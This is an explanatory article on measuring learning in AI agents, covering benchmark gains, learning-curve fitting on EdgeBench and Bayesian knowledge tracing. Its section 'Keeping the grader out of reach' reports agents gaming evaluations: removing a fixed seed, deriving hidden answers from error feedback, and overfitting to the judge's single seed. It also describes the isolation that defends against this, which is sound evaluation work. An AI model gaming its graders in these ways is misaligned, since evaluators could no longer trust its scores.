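The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.4's gain with its full history could be anywhere from 11% to 29%, so we can't tell whether it is really a worse learner than Sonnet 4.6. The real uncertainty is larger, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. They did so because the order of questions can't matter when nothing carries over, but a model's answers also vary for other reasons. On the garden-tool course, a single stateless run of 40 questions could easily score 0.07 above or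 below its true average of 0.30. That error alone could put the normalized gain anywhere from 29% to 42%. Averaging five stateless runs would cut the error to about 0.03. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) also matches each run to a stateless one with the same random seed, which may cancel some of the chance variation.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one task, a system lists the radio transmitters on a band from 90 successive scans, but a transmitter may be silent during any scan. Every system whose memory was wiped scored about 19.8 out of 90, while GPT-5.4 with its full history scored 46.2. In poker, experience sometimes lowered winnings. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won about 317 big blinds when its notes were blank for every hand, but only 115 when it kept them.

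Asawa guesses that purpose-built memory does so poorly because a model may be slow to revise what it has already written down, and extra processing can fill its context with irrelevant material. Stored information may also never reach the model. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in the Continual-ARC benchmark. It loaded only six notes before each task, so the model saw the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when one was available. A low gain doesn't show which step failed, so *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the system kept the information, found it again, used it, and did better as a result.

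Memory systems do better in other tests. In *SCLATE* (2026), every kind of memory beat having none, though adding a separate system to an agent's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The addition helped a lot when the built-in memory was too small. For example, the agent Hermes rejects new facts once its memory is full, and adding a system without that limit raised its accuracy to 77% with one model and 74% with another. Memory systems help less when the full history fits into the context. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 0.656 on a recall test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 0.666 for the plain history.

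None of the models in the table is recent. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues still listed only the original twelve systems, and the newest model was Claude Opus 4.7, from April. (The leaderboard's averages differ slightly from the paper's. Its top gain is 24.1%, which Sonnet 4.6 reaches both with its full history and in Claude Code.) *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) ran the somewhat newer Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks and measured an average normalized gain of 10.3% with Mem0 and 4.2% with ACE. Mem0's gain came entirely from fixing bugs and forecasting sales, and was zero or slightly negative on the other four tasks. These figures suggest that a newer model doesn't make up for a weak memory system, but they don't show how much the model could learn from its full history.

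### Luck over many attempts

Continual Learning Bench counts every question once, so luck can raise or lower a score. If a tester instead keeps the best of several attempts, luck can only raise the score. A system that learns nothing and succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, is a set of 134 long tasks, including reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal and writing machine-checked proofs. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and submit as they go. EdgeBench plots the best score so far, which can never fall. The average curves rise in a smooth S-shape, but repeated guessing could in principle also produce a smooth rise.

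The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each allowing twelve hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 out of 100 and the restarts 36.1.

The restarts also need a score for the times before twelve hours. After four hours, for example, the agent would have made two attempts, so EdgeBench averages the better score over every pair of the six. Suppose the six attempts scored 20, 25, 30, 30, 35 and 40. The expected best is 30 after one attempt, 34.3 after two and 40 after all six. To show that experience helped, a continuous run has to score higher than the expected best from restarts over the same amount of time, and Opus 4.8 did.

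The 6.9-point difference comes partly from unfinished work, which the continuous run keeps along with its knowledge. An agent that has written half a program in two hours can finish it in the next two, while a restarted agent has to start over. A tester could separate the two effects by giving one fresh copy of the agent only the unfinished files and another only the notes and feedback.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

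More attempts also give an agent more chances to study how the test produces its scores. During EdgeBench's development, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results would improve its chance of a high score. The best of its 311 submissions scored 1,501, while the average was 484.

EdgeBench's main defence is to separate the work from the judging. The agent works in one container (an isolated software environment) that holds the task materials and some local tests. When the agent submits its work, a server copies it into a second container with the hidden tests, returns only the feedback the task allows, and destroys that container. The server also limits how often the agent can submit. It grades a snapshot of the work at fixed intervals too, but never shows the agent those scores, so the researchers can track progress between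 submissions without giving the agent more to learn from.

An isolated agent can still cheat if the permitted feedback is too detailed. In a task about predicting fluid flow, the judge reported the size of the error on each hidden case. An agent treated these errors as equations and worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. In another task, an agent learned to control a simulated walking robot for the one random seed that the judge used. It scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes.

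Subtracting a stateless score would not expose the fluid-flow cheat. A copy with its memory wiped can't accumulate 400 error reports, so the cheat's whole effect would count as gain, even though what the agent learned from experience was the test's answers.

EdgeBench revised or excluded the affected tasks, made feedback less specific, used many hidden seeds and cut off internet access where the answers might be online. It acknowledges that these steps don't stop every attack. Stopping leaks can also conflict with teaching well, because the feedback that is most helpful to an honest learner often reveals the most about the test. One solution is to give generous feedback during practice and then measure learning on new questions without feedback. The garden-tool course already prevents hints from raising the score of the question they belong to, but the answer key would still have to be on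 a machine that the agent can't reach.

### Adding a skill or revealing one

Even when a gain survives all these controls, the lesson may have either given the system a new ability or prompted it to use one it already had. The starting score often can't distinguish the two. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical starting scores, and that both can improve with more training data. Models may therefore still differ in hidden abilities on EdgeBench's subset of 18 tasks, where their first attempts scored about the same, around 6.9 out of 100, even though the subset is meant to make later improvement depend less on prior knowledge. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability.

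The simplest test is to let the system try each problem many times before teaching it. If it already solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a lesson that raises this to once in two has probably made an existing solution more common. Many researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, mostly does this. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) disputes that conclusion. Its trained model solved more competition mathematics problems than the original even when both had many attempts. But it also describes the ability as dormant in the original model. The test can't rule that out, because a model may fail a thousand times and then succeed with a different prompt. The test is also useless for questions with only a few possible answers, because any system will eventually guess the right one.

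Another approach is to remove the information from the lesson. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained models without any human-labelled answers and matched or exceeded the results of human supervision on a variety of tasks. No teacher gave those models the answers, so they probably had much of the ability already. A tester of the garden-tool agent could similarly give one copy an equally long course on another company's database, with different conventions. If that copy then did as well on garden tools as the copies that took the original course, the original course had mainly reminded the agent of general habits, such as checking units.

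Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information a model absorbs during training. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its error in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these errors minus what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

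Here ℓᵢ is the error on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average error on new ones.

Suppose two models learn to sort claims into two groups from 300 examples. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per example, which is no better than tossing a coin, and end at 0.1. The first improves after only 5 examples, so its total loss is 5 × 1 + 295 × 0.1 = 34.5 bits. Subtracting the loss at its final rate, 300 × 0.1 = 30 bits, leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second needs 200 examples to improve, so its total loss is 200 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 210 bits and its EDL is 180 bits. Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models, but the first probably had the ability already.

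A low EDL is not proof, though, because Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove much of the uncertainty about a rule, so learning a simple new rule may take very few bits. Learning the expected answer format can also cause a quick early improvement that has little to do with the skill. Their definition of EDL is for changes to a model's weights, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that learns by taking notes.

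The most direct evidence comes from controlling a model's training data. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 5 billion parameters only on text suitable for American elementary schools, up to grade 5, and another of the same size on unfiltered text. They then tried to teach the first model more advanced mathematics. Three worked examples for each type of problem helped slightly with elementary material and not at all beyond it. Written explanations made no difference at either level.

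Further training gave the clearest result. Li and colleagues trained both models on the same mixture of material from all grades. On problems beyond grade 5, the unfiltered model improved considerably, while the elementary-school model improved only a little, no more than when it trained on elementary material alone. The training helped mainly the model that had already been exposed to the subject. If larger models behave the same way, much of what they seem to learn from such training was already present from earlier training. But Li and colleagues caution that in-context learning may be weaker in a model this small than in leading ones. Their method also requires training a model from scratch, so a tester can't apply it to a finished commercial model.

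## Fitting and extrapolating learning curves

A gain compares two totals, so the tester needs a learning curve to see whether a system was still improving when its course ended. To fit a curve, the tester picks a formula and adjusts its numbers until the curve passes as close as possible to the measured scores. Most formulas for learning have three such numbers: a starting level, a rate, and a ceiling that the score approaches.

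Suppose two agents on the garden-tool course both follow the formula

P(n) = C − (C − P₀)·e^(−rn)

where P(n) is the chance of a right answer after n opportunities, P₀ is the starting level, C is the ceiling and r is the rate. Both agents start at 0.30. The slow one has a rate of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.90, and the fast one has a rate of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.70. After 20 opportunities both are at 0.68, so a test at that point can't tell them apart. After 40, the slow agent is at 0.82 and the fast one at 0.70. Which of them is more teachable depends on how long the course lasts.

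### Power law or exponential

The formula above is an exponential, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion at every opportunity. For decades most psychologists preferred a power law, in which that distance shrinks by the same proportion each time the amount of practice doubles. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed this in 1981 as a general law of practice. For the time T that a person needs on the nth trial, it is

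T(n) = A + B·n^(−α)

where A is the fastest possible time, B is the room for improvement at the first trial and α is the rate.

*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) attributed the law to the way people group things. A learner who repeatedly meets the same few elements together starts to handle them as one chunk, in a single step. Small chunks recur often and help early, while large ones recur rarely, so later practice brings smaller gains. Rosenbloom and Newell put a limited version of the theory into a program, which needed fewer steps as it practised a reaction task with 1,023 possible signals, one for each pattern of ten lights with at least one lit.

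The choice of formula matters most for forecasts. Suppose a learner's error rate is 40% at the first opportunity and 20% at the fourth, and could eventually fall to zero. An exponential curve through those two points predicts an error rate of 1.25% at the sixteenth opportunity, while a power law predicts 10%.

Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the power law in 2000 by fitting power and exponential functions to the records of individual learners. The exponential fitted better. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, describe the earlier support for the power law as an artefact of averaging across people whose individual learning curves are closer to exponential. They also object that improvement is always fastest at the start under both formulas, whereas learners sometimes improve slowly at first. In a clear majority of the kinds of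 task they examined, the results favoured a delayed exponential, in which a slow period comes before rapid improvement.

Such a delay has more than one possible explanation. In alphabet arithmetic, people answer questions like "J + 7 = ?" (the answer is Q). Rickard compares two accounts of how they learn. In one, learners improve exponentially once they find a suitable strategy. In the other, they count through the letters at a constant speed until they begin to remember the answers. An agent working on an unfamiliar database could show either pattern. It might make no progress until it discovers what the table codes mean, or it might look everything up each time until its notes contain the answers.

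### How averaging creates a false power law

Ten hypothetical trainees all start by getting everything wrong. Each one's error rate falls exactly exponentially, so it is always the same fraction of the previous session's rate. That fraction is 5% for the quickest trainee, 15% for the next, and so on up to 95% for the slowest. The table shows their error rates in percent.

| Sessions | Quickest (keeps 5%) | Middling (keeps 55%) | Slowest (keeps 95%) | Average of all ten | Power law, 100/(n + 1) |
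|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 90 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 9 | 81 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1 | 66 | 11 | 11 |

The group's average error rate follows a power law almost exactly, although no individual trainee's does. If the average fell exponentially, it would keep halving with each session, as it did in the first, and reach 0.4% by the eighth. It falls more slowly because the quick learners soon make almost no errors, and from then on the average mostly reflects the slow learners. After 19 sessions, the power law predicts a 5% error rate, which is close to the average but wrong for nine of the ten trainees. Eight are below 1%, one is at about 5%, and the slowest is still at 38%.

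The effect occurs only when learners differ greatly. If all ten kept between 50% and 60% of their errors, the average would stay close to an exponential.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced a power law in language models to the same cause. Earlier work had found this power law when models made many independent attempts at a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline for each of 128 mathematics problems. The average over the problems still followed a power law, because a few problems had an extremely small p and stayed unsolved long after the rest.

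They also proved that the power law appears only when there are enough of these very hard items. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with all 159 harmful requests within the permitted number of attempts. It had no such hard items, and its curve fell faster than any power law. None of these models learned between attempts, so a power law in an average is not by itself a sign of learning.

Averages can hide jumps as well. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study of four tasks in which the group averages fitted a power law very well. A smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants, depending on the task, and the others improved in steps.

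Some individual records do favour the power law. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) examined the time between one failure and the next. For each individual, it fitted a power law, an exponential and a straight line to all the intervals except the last, then used each to predict the last. The power law had the smallest error most often in all three datasets. The series were short and measured something quite different from speed at a practised task, but the result is a good reason to test the power law on each new kind of data. A good way to test it is to predict a value that was left out of the fit.

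### EdgeBench and its curve

EdgeBench is the largest attempt so far to fit learning curves to AI agents. Its designers looked for tasks with a ceiling no current agent could reach and feedback an agent could use to improve. On the tasks with recorded human effort, experts had spent 57 hours on average and up to 320. The designers left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating a graphical interface, because a low score there might reflect weak vision rather than an inability to learn.

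Five models each worked on every task three times for 12 hours. The table shows the average final score out of 100 for three of the models.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 30.0 |
| Software engineering | 36 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 21.5 |
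| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

The other two models were GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. Running each of the 134 tasks three times gives 402 learning curves per model, or about 24,000 hours across all five models. Longer runs and side experiments presumably make up the rest of the study's roughly 38,000 hours.

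At each moment, EdgeBench averages the best scores so far over all the tasks. It then fits the formula

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

where t is the time in hours. Smax is the ceiling, and tmid is the time at which the average reaches half of it. β shows how sharply the progress is concentrated around that time. The starting level is zero in this formula, so tmid and β together describe the rate. The curve is called a log-sigmoid because it is a symmetrical S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width.

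The curves fit the data closely, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. The same formula fits the data for each of the six kinds of task, for 28-hour runs of four models on 80 tasks, and for 72-hour runs of two models on 18 tasks.

### Where the formula comes from

To explain this shape, EdgeBench treats a task's score as the sum of a network of many small units, such as passed tests or proved lemmas. Unlocking one unit makes the units connected to it easier to unlock. For example, a working program makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma helps with the next proof.

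Let x = S/Smax be the share of the reachable score that the agent has unlocked. New progress comes from links between unlocked and locked units. If any unlocked unit is about equally likely to help any locked unit, the strength of those links is proportional to x(1 − x). Progress is then slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the end because little remains to unlock.

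The theory also has to explain the logarithmic time scale. It assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a fixed factor, while the agent searches at a steady speed. If the factor were ten, the first level would take an hour, the next ten hours and the one after that a hundred. The difficulty that an agent has reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time, which gives

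dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) and integrating gives

log(x / (1 − x)) = β·log(t/tmid)

where the constant of integration has been chosen so that x is one half at tmid. Solving for x and multiplying by Smax produces the fitted formula. The equation also gives β a simple meaning: each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of unlocked to locked score by 2^β. With the published values of β, that factor is about 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for GPT-5.5.

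A real task has so few units that its learning curve may stall and jump. The theory predicts the smooth curve only for an average over many tasks with similar midpoints and speeds.

### From 12 hours to 72

The published parameters for Opus 4.8 are a ceiling of 0.55 (55 points), a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93. Those for GPT-5.5 are 0.60, 0.9 hours and 0.53. At 12 hours the formula gives Opus 4.8

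55 / (1 + (0.8/12)^0.93) = 55 / 1.081 ≈ 50.9

and the same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives 60 / 1.253 ≈ 47.9. The measured scores were 51.3 and 48.4. The next table continues both curves past the 12 hours of data.

| Hours | Opus 4.8, fitted | Opus 4.8, measured | GPT-5.5, fitted | GPT-5.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| 12 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
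| 24 | 52.8 | – | 51.0 | – |
| 56 | 54.0 | – | 54.0 | – |
| 72 | 54.2 | – | 54.6 | – |

The fitted curves cross at about 56 hours, after which GPT-5.5 would be ahead. However, the published ceilings are rounded to the nearest whole point, so the true fitted values could be up to half a point higher or lower. That rounding alone could put the crossing anywhere from about 35 to 95 hours. The data therefore can't support choosing GPT-5.5 for a three-day job on the basis of this crossing.

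The ceilings are also less certain than they look. At 12 hours, Opus 4.8 has reached 93% of its fitted ceiling and GPT-5.5 only 80%, so GPT-5.5's ceiling depends more on extrapolation. A different S-curve, the log-Gompertz, can match GPT-5.5's fitted log-sigmoid at 45 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours and stay within about 0.1 points of it in between, but its ceiling is 66 instead of 60.

GLM-5.1 is a more extreme case. It scored only 37.4 at 12 hours, fourth of the five models, but has the highest fitted ceiling (Smax), at 63. Taken literally, its curve would overtake that of Opus 4.8 after about 15 days of continuous work. EdgeBench describes Smax as the score attainable over the fitted period and warns against treating it as an absolute limit.

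Shorter forecasts were much more accurate. EdgeBench fitted each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the average scores from then until the twelfth hour. The typical error was below one point for all five models. GPT-5.4's scores differed most from the forecast, possibly because interruptions to OpenAI's service became more frequent after the sixth hour.

A straight line on the logarithmic time scale, fitted to the averages at 2, 4 and 6 hours, would have predicted an average of 54.3 for Opus 4.8 after 12 hours, which is 3 points too high. The log-sigmoid correctly predicted that Opus 4.8's improvement would slow, which is evidence in favour of the log-sigmoid. For GPT-5.5, a line fitted the same way would have been only 1.2 points too high, so the GPT-5.5 forecast hardly tests the S-shape.

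The step from 6.5 to 12 hours is also short on a logarithmic scale, since it is less than a doubling, while going from 12 to 56 hours multiplies the time by almost five. The 28-hour and 72-hour results don't test an extrapolation that long, because the researchers fitted those curves to the whole run instead of predicting the later part from the earlier part.

### Whether the curve is a law

EdgeBench calls its result a scaling law, by analogy with the formulas that relate a model's errors in initial training to the amount of data and computing power. It compares the log-sigmoid with four other formulas on the combined 12-hour, 28-hour and 72-hour data. The errors below are in points on the 100-point scale, and the last column shows the fraction of the ceiling the system has reached when progress is fastest.

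| Formula | Typical error | Progress is fastest at |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | 50% of the ceiling |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | 50% |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | 37% |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 63% |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | no ceiling |

The four S-curves differ by at most 0.014 points, far too little to identify the right one. EdgeBench acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because of the theory behind it. Even the straight line, which would eventually pass 100, has a typical error of less than one point. A straight line fitted to GPT-5.5's six published averages from 2 to 12 hours has an R² of 0.994, but it predicts a score of about 60 at 72 hours, while the log-sigmoid predicts 55. A high R² is therefore easy to get with smooth, rising averages and is weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well.

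The best score so far can't fall, which makes the curve smoother still. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and submits random work, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. Its expected best score after k submissions is

100·k/(k + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/k)

This is exactly a log-sigmoid, with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at one submission and a β of 1. The ten trainees produce nearly the same curve, because their average success rate is close to n/(n + 1). A log-sigmoid can therefore come from random guessing or from a mixture of exponential learners, without any network of units that help unlock one another.

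EdgeBench argues that repeated guessing should follow a Weibull curve, which fits slightly worse. Repeated guessing does follow that curve on a single task that the agent either passes or fails, but it need not for graded scores, as the random agent shows, or for an average over tasks of very different difficulty. The better evidence that Opus 4.8 learned is that its continuous runs beat repeated fresh starts. That comparison shows that experience helped, but not that progress is proportional to x(1 − x).

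Single runs look very different from the average learning curve. In one 12-hour run, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent worked on the masses of the two black holes that produced the signal. A smooth curve fitted to the first four hours would not have predicted this jump. EdgeBench found that the error of the fit falls steadily as the number of tasks averaged rises from one to all 134.

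The theory allows for jagged curves on single tasks, but some of its other assumptions are doubtful. EdgeBench notes that tasks with widely different midpoints or speeds would still produce a smooth S-shape, though not necessarily a log-sigmoid. The fitted numbers would then depend on the choice of tasks and the length of the runs. This may well be the case, since the six kinds of task have visibly different average curves. The log-sigmoid is a good summary of how these agents improved on these tasks over 12 hours, and it gave good forecasts a few hours ahead. Calling it a law of learning would require successful forecasts over much longer periods and on new sets of tasks.

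### Collecting data that can support a curve

Adding tasks usually makes an average more reliable than repeating the same tasks. If the aim is to generalize to other tasks of the same kind, the standard error of the average is

√((σ_task² + σ_run²/r) / N)

where N is the number of tasks, r is the number of runs of each, and σ_task and σ_run are the standard deviations between tasks and between runs of one task. Suppose scores vary by 20 points between tasks and by 10 points between runs. Three runs of 134 tasks then have a standard error of 1.8 points, and one run of 402 tasks, for the same amount of agent time, has 1.1. Three runs of only 18 tasks have 4.9. Repeated runs are still necessary for any claim about one particular task, since a single breakthrough may be luck. When comparing two systems on the same tasks, the tester should subtract their scores task by task before averaging, which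 removes much of the variation in difficulty.

The points on one curve are not independent measurements, because the best score at hour 8 includes whatever the agent achieved by hour 7. A tester can estimate the uncertainty in a ceiling by drawing whole tasks at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve, a thousand times over. If the ceiling ranges from 52 to 75 across these fits, the results should include that range alongside the best estimate.

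A held-out check should use formulas chosen before the tester sees the later data, and should include simple alternatives such as a straight line in log time. It is safest to extend a forecast by no larger a factor than the check covered. EdgeBench's check extended the time by a factor of 1.85, which would justify a forecast from 12 hours to about 22. Holding out some of the tasks as well as the later hours would show whether the curve holds for tasks it wasn't fitted to.

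The tester should also plot some individual runs and a score that can fall, such as that of the latest submission. EdgeBench's regular snapshots could provide such a score. Both the model and the software around it have to stay the same throughout, because the curve depends on both. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher at two hours and 4.4 points higher at twelve with a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8 when the software had it set a goal at the start and keep that goal active until it had checked the finished work.

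On the garden-tool course, a single run gives only one right or wrong answer per question, which is far too little data to fit three numbers. With 50 copies of the agent, the share of right answers at each question would have a standard error of at most 0.07. The tester should fit the first 20 questions separately from the last 20, because the renamed tables may cause a drop, and a single smooth curve through all 40 would hide the drop and the recovery.

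## Tracing which skills a system has acquired

Averaging many copies of the garden-tool agent gives a smooth curve, but the curve combines four skills and can't show which of them the agent has learned. Of the first 20 questions, 8 require the agent to leave out cancelled orders. An agent that has learned everything except that rule will level off at 12 right answers in 20, or 60%. Another agent may know all four rules and also level off at 60% because it makes careless mistakes on two questions in five. A lesson about cancelled orders would probably help the first agent but not the second.

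Education researchers call each skill a knowledge component and keep a separate record for it. The fifth question that involves Bristol's prices counts as the fifth opportunity to use that skill, wherever it comes in the course.

### Dividing a course into skills

When a question needs three skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026) shows how much this matters in records of students learning to program. When a wrong program counted as a failure of every skill in it, the error rate fell at first, then stalled, and finally rose sharply. The error rate fell with practice, and standard learning curves fitted it closely, when a language model instead judged each skill separately.

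The garden-tool course doesn't need a language model as judge. The agent's last query shows whether it used the right table and left out orders with status 3. If the agent converts prices outside the query, a mistake there often shows up in the answer, because Bristol's revenue comes out too large. Because there are only four rules, a program can calculate the answer that each combination of missing rules would produce and look for a match with the agent's answer.

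Any division into skills is a guess that the tester should check. If a group of tasks shares one skill, errors should fall with practice, and a flat or jagged error curve suggests that the group mixes several skills. *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of splitting "addition" into single-digit and multi-digit addition when the data justify it. *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) used this check to compare a set of skills written by a language model with a baseline set. The power law of practice fitted the model-written set slightly better, with an R² of 0.21 against 0.18, but neither division explained much of the variation in errors.

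Software can also search for a way to group problems by skill. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes a program whose grouping predicted students' answers as well as an expert's did, with fewer skills. On artificial data, where the true grouping was known, the program recovered only part of it, so a grouping can predict answers well and still misidentify the skills.

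With an AI system, the tester can check a skill more directly by teaching only that skill. The tester gives a wiped copy of the agent a note containing only the rule about Bristol's prices. If this is a single skill for the agent, the copy should convert prices correctly on all 12 questions that need the rule. If it converts them correctly in questions about sales totals but not in questions about average order value, the tester should count two skills.

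### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in the mid-1990s for computer tutors, which used it to decide when a student could move on. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or doesn't, and estimates the probability of knowing it from the learner's right and wrong answers. Each skill has four parameters:

- L₀ is the probability that the learner knows the skill before the first question.
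- T is the probability of learning it at one opportunity.
- G, the guess rate, is the probability of a right answer without the skill.
- S, the slip rate, is the probability of a wrong answer despite having it.

Let L be the current probability that the learner knows the skill. Bayes' rule gives a new value L′ that depends on the answer:

after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

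after a wrong answer, L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The learner may also have learned something from the question or the feedback, so a learning step follows:

L_next = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose L is 0.20, the guess rate is 0.20, the slip rate is 0.10 and the learning probability is 0.15. A right answer gives

L′ = 0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

and the learning step raises this to 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.15 ≈ 0.60. Two more right answers would bring the probability to 0.89 and then 0.98. If the first answer had been wrong, L′ would have been only 0.03, and the learning step would have brought it back to 0.18.

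A poorly chosen set of parameters can produce odd results. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, worked out which values make sense. A learner who knows the skill should be more likely to answer correctly than one who doesn't, so G + S must be below 1. They also require that a wrong answer never raise the final estimate, which means that L₀ has to be greater than

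(1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

In the example, this limit is 0.17, just below the starting value of 0.20. *BEAGLE* (2026), which uses knowledge tracing to control a simulated student, breaks the rule with parameters from earlier work. Its starting probability is 0.10 and its limit is 0.27, so one wrong answer raises the estimate to 0.26.

That result can make sense when wrong answers lead to hints. In the garden-tool course, the agent gets hints only after a mistake, so it may well learn more from a wrong answer than from a right one. The standard model uses the same learning probability, T, after either answer. A tester could instead estimate one probability for questions with hints and another for questions without.

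### Three explanations of the same curve

The four parameters are supposed to describe the learner, but different values can produce the same average curve. Beck and Chang (2007) gave three such sets of values in *Identifiability*. The last two columns of the table follow from those sets.

| Set | Knows it at the start | Learning | Guess | Slip | Right on question 1 | Right on both questions 1 and 2 |
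|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowledge" | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 53% | 51% |
| "Guess" | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 53% | 39% |
| "Reading Tutor" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 53% | 31% |

All three sets predict the same share of right answers at every opportunity, but the "Knowledge" set implies that more than half the learners know the skill at the start, while the "Reading Tutor" set implies that almost none do. Beck and Chang calculated that learners would need 24 opportunities to reach a 95% chance of knowing the skill under the "Knowledge" set and 32 under the "Reading Tutor" set. (The rounded parameters give 21 and 29 learning steps.) A tutor would therefore stop the lessons at different times depending on which set its software found.

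*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* shows that the average curve is an exponential with only three parameters, like the one in the previous section. In the notation used here, it is

P(n) = (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of the opportunity. The curve reveals the ceiling 1 − S, the learning probability T and the initial distance from the ceiling, (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). That distance is about 0.42 for all three of Beck and Chang's sets. A higher guess rate and a lower starting probability cancel each other out.

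Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that this isn't a real identifiability problem. They used an existing mathematical result to show that, under mild conditions, the complete data determine all four parameters. The last column of the table shows why. If nobody guesses, nearly all learners who answer the first question correctly also answer the second correctly, but if most correct answers are guesses, many of those learners get the second one wrong. Averaging the individual records into a single curve removes this difference.

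Getting that information takes many records. With 50 copies of an agent, the share that gets both questions right has a standard error of about 0.07, so the first two questions alone could barely distinguish 51% from 39%. The rest of each record would help, but a single run of the course would not be enough.

Doroudi and Brunskill think researchers have confused identifiability with another problem, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict the idea behind the model. They show that this can happen when people learn in a way the model doesn't allow for. For example, the best fit might imply that students do better on a skill before they learn it than after.

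Some fits to Beck and Chang's own data were implausible. They treated each of 3,532 English words as a skill and used records from 360 children reading aloud to a computer. An ordinary fit implied that children would need 5,306 opportunities to learn "Rome" and 22,313 to learn "twist". Beck and Chang then added prior distributions, which pull each parameter towards values they considered reasonable unless there is strong evidence against them in the data. The estimates fell to 16 and 15. The fit predicted new answers hardly any better or worse than before, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed the implausible estimates.

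### The additive factors model and deep knowledge tracing

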